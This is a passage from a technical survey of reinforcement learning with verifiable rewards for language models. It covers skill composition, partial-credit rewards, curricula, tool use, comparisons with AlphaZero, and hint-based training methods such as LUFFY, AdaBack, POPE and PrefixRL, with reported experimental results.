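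How skills are arranged in the pretraining data may matter as much as how often they appear. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two versions of their grammar model that saw reductions about equally often, but reductions tended to follow one another in the first version's data and were more scattered in the second's. Only the first version went on to merge many rules during reinforcement learning. The model needed some experience of using one reduction after another, as well as having seen each rule.

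### What makes a combination new

The parts being combined have to be operations that someone can test separately. If tokens counted as parts, every unsolved programming problem would be composition-limited, because every program is a combination of tokens the model already knows, and the category would be useless. Even with testable operations as the parts, many unseen combinations are routine. For example, a model that can add doesn't acquire a new skill when it adds two numbers it has never seen together.

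A stricter criterion requires training to bring the combination into effective support. The trained model should also solve combinations that were not in its training, preferably deeper ones, because it might have memorised the particular combinations that earned rewards. If we ignore their extra arguments, 25 functions form 625 ordered pairs but almost ten million chains of five. A model that is trained on pairs and then solves chains of five can't be relying on memorised combinations.

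A model that solves deeper problems might only be repeating the same step more times. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* by representing Countdown solutions as trees. The expression (a + b) × (c − d) splits the work evenly between two branches, whereas a + (b × (c − d)) puts nearly all of it on one side. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers and also used tree shapes that had not appeared in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and continued to struggle with trees that lean to the right. Combinations with the same number of steps can therefore differ a lot in difficulty.

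The grammar model of Abdulsalam and colleagues meets both criteria. On the two hardest levels, its base version solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. The trained version solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts, and both levels were harder than anything in its training. Training added a set of shorter methods, which were needed because the token limit was deliberately set too low for applying one rule at a time. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of these problems.

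A repeat of the experiment had Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits. Fine-tuning taught it to remove one gate at a time, which the token limit again made impossible on harder problems. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts, while the fine-tuned model rarely solved any within 1,024. All of the GRPO model's solutions merged several removals into one step. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a merged rule that training had never demonstrated or required. The fine-tuned model used no such rule. Nine circuits is a small sample, but this transfer is hard to explain as memorisation.

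The string experiment of Yuan and colleagues also meets both criteria, since the test used different functions and longer chains. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama had already been trained on a great deal of text, so reinforcement learning may have amplified a pattern of composition that was already there. Nested function calls are common in ordinary code. Reinforcement learning may also have partly restored a pattern that was weakened by the fine-tuning that taught the functions. All 116,000 fine-tuning examples applied a single function, and the model's main mistake afterwards was to apply only one. Testing the original Llama on the same chains, with the code for each function in the prompt, would help show whether it could already compose functions.

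Success at combining existing skills is also little evidence that a model can learn skills it lacks. When He and colleagues tested their sequence-trained models on tasks that needed unfamiliar skills, such as working in several dimensions, performance improved only modestly. *OMEGA* tested problems that need a different solution strategy from the one practised in training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the familiar problems, but accuracy on those needing a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

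## Graded rewards, easier problems and feedback from an environment

A model that never earns a reward on a problem needs outside help, but it doesn't have to be given a solution. RLVR always uses some outside information, because people choose the problems and build the verifier. They can also give partial credit, add easier problems, or let the model act in an environment that responds, such as a search engine or a game.

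| Outside information | What the model can learn from it | What a trainer needs to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | What to attempt | A source of questions |
| A pass/fail check | Whether an attempt worked | The answer, or a way to test one |
| Partial credit | Which failed attempts came closest | A measure of progress, which may require the solution |
| An ordering by difficulty | Skills that carry over to harder problems | Related problems at several levels |
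| Observations from a tool | Missing facts, or the result of an action | A working tool |
| An opponent | Whether its play beats a rival's | The rules of the game |

A pass/fail check reveals least when success is rare. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, one verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit at even odds, about 0.011 bits at one success in 1,000, and nothing if the model always fails. A score for how many of ten tests a program passes can carry up to 3.5 bits, and it can differ between two programs that both fail.

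Some graders contain much more of the solution than others. A proof checker uses only the rules of logic, while a grader that compares each attempt with a reference answer must already contain that answer. If a model learns something new from partial credit, part of the new behaviour may have come from the grader.

### Partial credit for a film quotation

Clay and colleagues repeated their film-quotation experiment with a graded reward based on edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. For an output $y$ and target line $\tau$, the reward is

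$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D(y,\tau)}{\max(|y|,|\tau|)}\right)$$

where $D$ is the edit distance and the bars denote length. The target has 68 characters. An output that stops after "life is like a box of chocolates" lacks 36 of them and earns 0.47, where the pass/fail reward would give it nothing.

| Model | Produces the line before training | After pass/fail training | After edit-distance training |
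|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the pass/fail reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps before it learned the line. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B's pass/fail run as a failure, although its success rate rose twentyfold. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model has a vanishing chance of producing. The quotation results support this only for behaviour that turns up about once in 200 tries. The edit-distance reward didn't help Qwen3-8B, or any of the copies the researchers had first trained to avoid the line. When outputs are unrelated to the target, small differences in edit distance may reflect little more than length and common letters.

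This grader also contains the whole target. Someone who had never heard the line could work it out from the scores alone. For example, the score for a guess of 68 e's shows how many e's the line contains, and further guesses would locate them.

### A competition problem with five milestones

The same team tried partial credit on a single AIME problem, which asks how many ordered pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(4x-3y)(3x+2y)$. The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

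A 32-billion-parameter language model checked each attempt for five milestones:

| Milestone | Credit |
|---|---|
| Set up the algebra correctly | 0.05 |
| Find how $x$ and $y$ are related | 0.05 |
| Apply the limits of ±100 | 0.10 |
| Count the pairs for at least one case | 0.15 |
| Subtract the double-counted origin | 0.25 |

A correct final answer earned 1, and the answer 118, which comes from forgetting the overlap, earned 0.6. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of samples before training, 10.2% after pass/fail training and 92.2% after training with the milestones. Some of its solutions took a different route from the worked derivation that the researchers used to fine-tune another copy of the model.

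The milestones made learning more effective, but the starting model already solved the problem in 3.9% of samples, so a batch of 64 had a 92% chance of containing a correct answer. The grader also started with an outline of the solution and a description of the most likely mistake. Because the team trained and tested on the same problem, the result doesn't show whether the model learned anything it could use on other problems.

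Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. A copy trained to avoid the correct solution never recovered it, but its average graded reward rose to about 0.6. The wrong answer 118 earns that same reward, so the copy may have learned to give that answer instead.

### Partial credit without outside knowledge

Writing milestones by hand for thousands of problems is impractical, so several methods estimate progress by sampling. VinePPO, for example, has the model finish an answer several times from each intermediate point, then scores each step by how much it changes the success rate. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests such methods on a graph puzzle. Ten branches meet at a central node, and the model has to list the ten nodes from the centre to the end of a given branch. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved it.

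VinePPO never succeeded either. If every continuation fails, every step scores zero, so the supposedly dense reward provides no more signal than the pass/fail one. A method that encourages varied answers also failed. All the methods worked on a smaller graph that the starting model solved about 20% of the time.

Prakash and Buvanesh then added outside knowledge by having more capable models score the steps. These models solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and at least half of their step scores were non-zero. The model in training still failed, and its outputs often collapsed into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the scoring models worked too differently from the model in training. If so, a grader needs to supply information that the model lacks in a form that the model can use.

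### Unit tests and the DELTA experiments

Programming problems offer a way to give partial credit without a known solution. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built DELTA, a set of programming problems that includes puzzles based on the 2010 game Manufactoria. The model has to write a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, in a language invented for the experiment. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern. Anyone can check a tape for the pattern without knowing how to write the program, so the tests don't give the solution away.

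Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 HAS test problems in 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then used different rewards to train it on 742 other problems from the same family.

| Reward | Share of programs that pass every test |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail throughout | No progress |
| Share of tests passed, throughout | Below 0.01% |
| Share of tests passed, then pass/fail | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

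When the reward was the share of tests passed, progress levelled off after about 100 steps, probably because a program can reliably earn partial credit without detecting the pattern. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test in which the robot should be accepted. A pass/fail reward removes that credit, but it helps only once some programs pass every test. The model sampled 16 programs for each of 48 problems at each training step, so it produced 345,600 programs in 450 steps. Even if only one in 10,000 passed every test, the model would have had about 35 successes to learn from during the apparent standstill.

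After the staged training, the model solved essentially all the test problems. This is much better evidence of expansion than the AIME experiment, because the starting model had failed 12,800 times and neither the problems nor the tests contained a program to copy. That many failures puts the starting model's average success rate below about one in 4,300. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family showed the same long standstill and sudden rise.

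The staged recipe doesn't always work. On a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, but no program passed them all. Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the standstill on HAS. When they reused successful programs in later training batches, the jump came sooner but the final climb was slower. Adding the failed tests to the model's context so that it could revise its program made the jump come even sooner, but training became less stable.

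### How easier problems make harder ones reachable

On the graph puzzle, adding easier problems to the training data worked where partial credit had failed. Prakash and Buvanesh replaced half the training data with smaller graphs, which had five branches and five-node paths. The model then learned to solve the large graphs too, with an ordinary pass/fail reward. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones.

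This works like the earlier example of three unusual moves, and the effect grows with the length of the problem. If a problem takes $L$ steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability $q$, it solves the problem with probability $q^L$.

| Chance of getting each step right | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 35 trillion |
| 90% | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
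| 99% | 95% | 86% | 64% |

When the model gets each step right 50% of the time, it can learn only from the five-step problems. Practice on those raises its per-step accuracy to 90%, and it then earns rewards regularly on the 15-step problems and occasionally on the 45-step problems.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved a version of this for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If $\Delta$ is roughly the chance of getting a step right, the training signal from problems of length $L$ is proportional to

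$$\Delta^L (1 - \Delta)$$

The factor $\Delta^L$ makes the signal tiny while the problems are still too long, and the factor $1-\Delta$ shrinks it again once the model has almost mastered each step. If the next problems are only a few times longer, the model begins to earn rewards on them while the shorter ones still provide a useful signal, so it progresses steadily. If they are much longer, the short problems provide almost no signal by the time the model starts to solve the long ones, and training stays on a long plateau before a sudden jump. The researchers saw both patterns when they trained a language model to multiply numbers of various lengths, and some runs with large gaps between lengths never left the plateau.

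In this theory, the model trains on all the problems at once, with no schedule from easy to hard, and learns the short ones first because those earn rewards. The proof assumes that the network can already perform each operation and only has to learn which instruction to apply at each step, so it covers combining existing skills but not acquiring new ones.

An easier problem helps only if it teaches something the harder one requires. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in graphs with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and stop, which is useless on a graph with ten. Graphs with two-node paths didn't help either, because the model could read the answer directly from the list of connections. Mixing all the sizes worked, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which problems will help.

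DELTA has an even clearer example. Sun and colleagues first trained a model on basic Manufactoria problems, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The two families were of similar difficulty but taught different skills. The model mastered HAS almost completely after training on a family about matching colour patterns, but its success rate stayed low after training on a family that treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers.

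Software can choose the order in which a learner practises subtasks. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm that picked the subtasks on which the learner was improving fastest and returned to any on which it was getting worse. The learner solved a Minecraft maze that it could not solve by training on the maze directly, and it learned about ten times as fast as with randomly chosen subtasks. People still had to supply subtasks that prepared the learner for the maze.

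### Why more rounds differ from more samples

A tool can supply information while the model is still working on its answer. In each round, the model takes an action $a_t$, such as a search, and the environment returns an observation $o_{t+1}$. If $h_t$ is everything that has happened so far, the probability of a trajectory $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

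The model provides only the $\pi$ terms. A fact it would almost never write unaided can enter the trajectory with near certainty once it runs the right search.

Extra rounds differ from extra samples because each round can use what earlier rounds found. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may need to look up the film to get the director's name, then look up the director. If each attempt allows only one search, the agent has to guess either the director or the nationality. More attempts give it more guesses, but no attempt can use what another one found.

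Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure both quantities with pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each can take up to $T$ rounds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, rewarding only answers that exactly matched the correct one. The model had one tool, which searched ten paragraphs, two of which held the relevant facts. The table shows the results of 64 attempts at each of 100 "bridge" questions, which are meant to require one search after another.

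| Searches allowed per attempt | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 9% |
| 1 | 67% | 71% |
| 2 | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 77% | 81% |

Access to the tool raised the base model from 3% to 77%, while training added only four points. Most of the gain came from the first search, so the agent could often answer or guess without a chain of searches.

With one attempt and five searches, the trained model scored slightly lower than the base model, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It overtook the base model at around four attempts and had its largest lead at 64. This is the reverse of the pattern that Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enabled the agent to solve questions that the base model could not solve with any number of samples.

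The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The trained model gained five bridge questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. On 100 questions that need two independent searches, it again gained five and lost one. The combined result of ten gains and two losses is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 25. But 64 failures on any one question are still consistent with a success rate of up to 4.6%. The study also used only one model and one training run, and the bridge score had been 78% 150 steps before the end of training.

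In all five newly solved bridge questions, the base model had found the right first paragraph but had not followed it up correctly. Zhai and colleagues describe the mechanism as reweighting, since training made the model more likely to use search results in ways the base model already could.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared trained agents with their base models on four tasks, including writing code over several rounds, querying databases and crossing a grid without falling into holes. The trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. When the researchers allowed only a few rounds per attempt, the lead shrank, and on some tasks the base models came out ahead.

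Given the same situation, the trained agent chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time in coding and 42.8% on the grid. After the researchers inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly improved the agent's ability to notice and fix errors, which takes extra rounds and depends on feedback from the environment.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely the trained agent's behaviour was before training. Under the base model, the agent's individual actions were nearly as likely as the base model's own. But small differences at each step accumulated, and over whole successful trajectories the log-probabilities under the two models differed by about 228. A typical trajectory was therefore about $10^{99}$ times as likely after training. Many other trajectories could also have solved the task, so the base model's success rate wasn't necessarily $10^{99}$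 times lower.

### What AlphaZero had that language models lack

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best-known case of learning without outside solutions. It started with random weights, trained on no human games, and reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It learned behaviour that its starting network would almost never have produced, but it had three kinds of help that most language models don't get.

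Chess has exact rules that determine which moves are legal, what position follows each move, and who has won. A position usually allows a few dozen moves, so even random play finishes games and produces winners, whereas random text practically never produces a proof. Language also involves longer sequences. Clay and colleagues put the well-known successes of earlier reinforcement learning at 250 to 3,000 actions, compared with more than 10,000 for a long conversation.

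AlphaZero also searched before each training move, running 800 simulations of how the game might continue and using its network to decide which moves to explore. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, and the network then trained to imitate them. These moves served much the same purpose as a teacher's solutions, but they came from the network's own estimates and the rules of the game. Ordinary RLVR samples whole answers and has no comparable step that improves an answer before the model learns from it.

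Finally, it had an opponent of equal strength. A player facing a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, so each game's result is nearly as informative as a win/loss result can be. The opponent also improves at the same pace, so the problems get gradually harder. In theorem proving, the difficulty of a theorem doesn't adjust to the strength of the prover.

| | AlphaZero | Language model: formal proofs and code | Language model: open-ended writing |
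|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check of the result | Yes | Yes for proofs; tests can miss errors in code | No |
| Exact rules for each step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search that improves the training examples | Yes | Possible, but not part of standard RLVR | Possible, but with no exact rules to guide it |
| Opponent of matched strength | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge before reinforcement learning | None | Pretraining | Pretraining |

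Some researchers have tried to give language models the opponent they lack. Prakash and Buvanesh describe one method in which two copies of a model play an adversarial word game, and another in which a model learns to defend correct answers against misleading critics. In a third approach, a model writes its own tasks and checks. All three can produce rewards without outside solutions. But a word game or an invented task is only practice for something else, whereas AlphaZero's actual goal was to win at chess. As the two intermediate families in DELTA showed, practice at the right level of difficulty can still fail to transfer.

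## Training on correct solutions from outside the model

With partial credit, easier problems or tools, the model still writes its own solutions. A trainer can also supply a correct solution and use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on it. This works even on a problem the model has failed a thousand times, because the model doesn't have to sample a correct solution itself.

Fine-tuning on outside solutions changes the scores of unlikely tokens far more than RLVR does. If the model gives a token in the solution probability $\pi$, fine-tuning raises that token's score in proportion to $1-\pi$, so the least likely tokens get the largest increase. RLVR updates a token only when the model samples it, which multiplies the average update by $\pi$. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the fine-tuning update is about a million times larger than the average RLVR update.

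### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from the much larger R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's at every number of attempts, whereas the RLVR models' curves crossed those of their base models. They conclude that distillation can bring in reasoning patterns that the base model lacks. However, DeepSeek used far more data for the distillation than a typical RLVR run uses, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of data.

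In a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, once by fine-tuning on solutions and once by reinforcement learning with DAPO. On the 272 Minerva problems, the base model's pass@256 was 63.2%. Fine-tuning raised it to 66.9%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.2%. With one attempt per problem, reinforcement learning scored higher, at 40.8% compared with 36.0% for fine-tuning.

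The table counts the problems that each method gained and lost relative to the base model, with 256 attempts per problem.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning: gained | Fine-tuning: lost | RL: gained | RL: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| MATH-500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Fine-tuning's lead over the base model on Minerva alone could be luck, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 nearly one time in five. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the totals, in which fine-tuning gained 97 problems and lost 46, while reinforcement learning gained 45 and lost 110. On AIME 2024, which the table omits, fine-tuning gained four problems and lost four, while reinforcement learning gained more than it lost.

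Both methods trained on the same problems, but fine-tuning used whole solutions, whereas reinforcement learning used only a check of the final answer. The experiment therefore measures how much the solutions helped. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning would do worse than fine-tuning if it had the solutions too. Most of the methods below try to give reinforcement learning the information in such solutions.

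### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Researchers can fine-tune a model until it succeeds often enough to earn rewards, then switch to reinforcement learning. This combination worked for the film quotation and for Qu's digit strings.

Training on correct solutions from outside the model can also give poor results. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. Most such problems come with a solution written by a person. The table compares several ways of using those solutions. The last row is POPE, which gives the model the opening of a solution as a hint.

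| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning on human openings with the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| RL without solutions | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL with human openings as hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

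Fine-tuning on the human solutions barely helped the model solve those same problems, and it lowered the model's AIME score by 14 points. According to the researchers, a model that makes many passes over the solutions memorises them, and its samples then vary too little for later reinforcement learning to explore. With few passes, it does not write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning with few passes solved practically no more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

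In the first row, the untrained model now solves 0.6% of attempts on problems selected because it had always failed them. If that were the true rate on each problem, 128 straight failures would happen about half the time. This is why plain reinforcement learning could make so much progress on a supposedly unsolvable set, so POPE's advantage over plain reinforcement learning is a better measure of how much the hints help than its advantage over the base model.

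### Adding an outside solution to the group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that adds an outside solution to the GRPO group. For each problem, the group contains seven answers sampled from the model and one correct solution that DeepSeek-R1 wrote earlier. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, without GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation.

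The method shifts automatically from imitation to ordinary RLVR as the model improves. If all seven of the model's answers are wrong, the average reward, including the outside solution, is 0.125. The outside solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125, so there is an update, whereas plain GRPO would have none. If six of the seven are right, the average is 0.875, and the outside solution gets an advantage of +0.125, the same as each of the model's correct answers.

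Policy gradient assumes that the samples came from the model. To correct for text from elsewhere, the software multiplies each token's contribution by the model's probability for it, $\pi$, divided by the source's probability. Yan and colleagues set the source's probability to 1, partly because the two models split text into tokens differently. This leaves the factor $\pi$, which makes the push on an outside token's score proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. Training therefore barely raises the scores of unlikely tokens, which are the ones the model most needs to learn.

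LUFFY replaces $\pi$ in the objective with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$, which changes the push to

$$\frac{0.1}{(\pi+0.1)^2}\;\pi(1-\pi)$$

These are the resulting pushes, before the software multiplies them by the advantage:

| Model's probability for the outside token | Fine-tuning | Plain mixing | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
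| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Simply mixing R1's solutions into training made the model's outputs lose variety much faster than ordinary RLVR did, because it mostly reinforced the parts of those solutions to which the model already gave a high probability. LUFFY shifts the emphasis to tokens with a probability of around 10%, but it still reinforces a token at 0.1% less than a twentieth as strongly as one at 10%.

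LUFFY scored an average of 6.4 points higher than earlier RLVR methods across six mathematics benchmarks. Plain RLVR could train Llama-3.1-8B only on simplified problems, while LUFFY could also train it on harder ones. But the method seems to depend on the kind of solution, since Qu and colleagues could not get it to train stably on their hard problems with human-written solutions.

Another option is to fine-tune only where reinforcement learning fails. During reinforcement learning, ReLIFT sets aside the questions that the model keeps getting wrong, obtains solutions for them, and interleaves rounds of fine-tuning on those solutions. This gives the model a strong training signal on problems it would otherwise learn nothing from, while it continues to learn from its own answers on the rest.

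The outside help can be as small as one token. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) first trains one copy of a model with reinforcement learning, then uses it to guide a second copy that starts from the same base. When the second copy picks a token to which the trained copy assigns a much lower probability, the method resamples that token from the trained copy. One answer in each group of 16 gets this help, and only during the first 60 steps. The trained copy saves the second copy some searching, but it learned from its own samples, so it can't supply anything that reinforcement learning from this base would not have found.

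### Starting partway through a solution

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will write the whole solution correctly about six times in a million. Given the first five steps, it finishes correctly 0.24% of the time, and given the first eight, 9% of the time. Giving the model enough of a correct solution therefore lets it earn rewards on a problem it would almost never solve on its own.

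Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, use this argument to justify training from the end backwards. The trainer first supplies nine steps, and the model practises the tenth. Once it has learned that step, the trainer supplies eight, and so on. If practice raises each step from 30% to 90%, the success rates are as follows:

| Steps supplied | Success without practice | Success once the model has learned the later steps |
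|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 9% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.0006% | 12% |

A first success without hints takes about 169,000 attempts on average. Getting a first success at each of the ten stages takes about 56 attempts in total. Learning requires more than one success per stage, but the number of attempts needed now grows slowly with the length of the solution.

The idea is older than reasoning models. In *Backplay* (2018), Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues trained game-playing agents from a single demonstration by starting them near its end and moving the start backwards. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made an early attempt to apply the idea to a language model, using a fine-tuned Llama-2 model on GSM8K. Amani and colleagues describe the gains as negligible, but the 2024 paper suggests that a harder dataset with more steps might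 give better results.

Real solutions don't split into ten equal steps, and problems differ in how much help they need. AdaBack, the method of Amani and colleagues, adjusts the hint for each problem separately. It starts by revealing a random fraction of the solution. The next hint is longer if the model's average reward falls below a threshold, and shorter or possibly removed if the reward reaches it.

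One test of AdaBack used a task that was designed to make the alternatives fail. The input is a row of 16 bits. For each input bit, the model writes a bit of its own choice and then a check bit. The check bit must be 1 if the input bit, the chosen bit and the previous check bit add up to an odd number, and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses the check bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 right. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on 1,024 solved examples taught it only to write the right number of bits, and reinforcement learning after that made no progress. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 iterations. R3, an earlier method that mixes hints of all lengths from the start, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

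The hints also made each example more informative. When the hints supply everything but the last step, the model tries both values of its own bit on the same input. The rewards then show that flipping that bit flips the correct check bit, which a single solved example can't reveal.

### Why practice with hints helps without them

The ten-step example assumes that the model can sometimes take the first step. Suppose instead that the model produces that step only once in 10,000 tries. Backward training can raise the success rate on each of the other nine steps to 90%, but without hints the model still solves the problem only once in about 26,000 attempts, because it almost never writes the first step. Zhou and Li's Countdown model could similarly complete many solutions whose openings it no longer wrote.

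Hints can help with such a problem only if practice at continuing from the opening also makes the model more likely to write that opening itself. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reuse your FLOPs* that it can. Their method, PrefixRL, trains a model on a mixture of original problems and problems followed by part of a correct solution. It trains the model only on what the model writes after this hint, not on the hint itself. In one experiment, they left the original problems out of training and the model still got better at them, though this took much longer when every hint covered most of the solution.

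The model did more than copy the hints. On one problem, many of the hints mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the answers the model gave with a hint did too. That share fell steadily during training, while an approach through Dirichlet's theorem, which fewer than 2% of answers had used, became more common. The same changes appeared in its answers to the problem without a hint. This evidence comes from a keyword search on one problem, but it fits the earlier point that rewarding an answer in one situation changes the answers in others because they share weights.

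POPE relies on the same kind of transfer. For each hard problem, the trainer looks for the shortest opening of the human solution from which the base model succeeds at least once, to use as a hint. It then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without hints. Qu and colleagues think the transfer happens because reasoning models go back over earlier steps. When a model restates the hint in its own words and checks it, the model passes through points that it might also reach without the hint.

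They tested this by changing one instruction to tell the model to continue from the hint without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. The model then learned to depend on the hint, doing better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them.

Hints also kept easy problems from interfering with learning on hard ones. Adding 1,000 easier problems to the training set lowered plain reinforcement learning's single-attempt score on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. With hints, the score was 14.0% even with the easier problems included. Easier problems had helped on the graph puzzle, but there they exercised exactly the skill that the harder ones needed. In a two-problem version of the POPE experiment, a closely related easy problem sped up learning slightly and an unrelated one slowed it down a lot.

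### What the theory of hints promises

Setlur and colleagues prove two results about PrefixRL, assuming that the supplied solutions are correct and that some setting of the model's weights would reproduce them all. The first is that any model that does as well as possible on the mixture of hinted and original problems also does as well as possible on the originals.

The second concerns cost. For an idealised version of the method, the shortfall after $T$ updates is at most of order

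$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}}$$

plus an error from estimating rewards with a limited number of samples. Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\mu$ is the source of the solutions. If the solutions are the base model's own rare successes, the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts it took to find them. For a success rate of one in 10,000, it is about $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2. In the worst case, plain reinforcement learning needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the solution, while PrefixRL needs a number that grows polynomially.

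This is consistent with the lower bounds on coverage described earlier, because someone still has to find the first solution, and finding it by sampling from the base model takes 10,000 attempts on average. PrefixRL does this search once and then reuses the solution, whereas an ordinary run may sample a rare success, take one small training step and not see another success for a long time.

In the main experiments, the solutions came from the base model itself. The researchers chose 1,000 problems on which a Llama-3.1-8B model, already distilled on reasoning data, had failed 512 times, and kept sampling from it until it had solved each one. The results are therefore about getting more out of the model's own rare successes. On the original problems, PrefixRL ended 45 percentage points above the best alternative, which was fine-tuning on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning.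 It also needed about half the computation, including the initial search.

### Problems that stay unsolved without help

In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems, and it failed every attempt on 147 of them. They then trained it with GRPO on all 2,000 problems for 1,200 steps. At the end of training, more than three quarters of the 147 were still unsolved in eight attempts.

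They then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write solutions in numbered steps, and showed the untrained student part of each one.

| Share of the solution shown | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| A quarter | 34.0% |
| Half | 53.6% |
| Three quarters | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

Showing the model a quarter of the solution was enough to produce a usable signal on a third of these problems. For training, Zhu and Han kept 128 problems that the stronger model had solved. Their method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), stores a maximum hint length for each problem and picks a random length up to that maximum each time the problem comes up. If at least half of the model's eight answers are right, the length used becomes the new maximum, and the maximum never increases.

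This rule is meant to reduce the model's dependence on hints. AdaBack lengthens the hint after a failure, so the hint tends to settle at a length where the model succeeds with some help. After 1,200 steps, about 40% of AdaBack's training was on problems with no hint, compared with about 60% for MFC.

The table lists results for the main hint methods. Every score is for problems without hints, but the models and tests differ between rows, so scores can only be compared within a row.

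| Method and test | Before training | Plain RL | RL with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE: hard training problems, 16 attempts | 7.4% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
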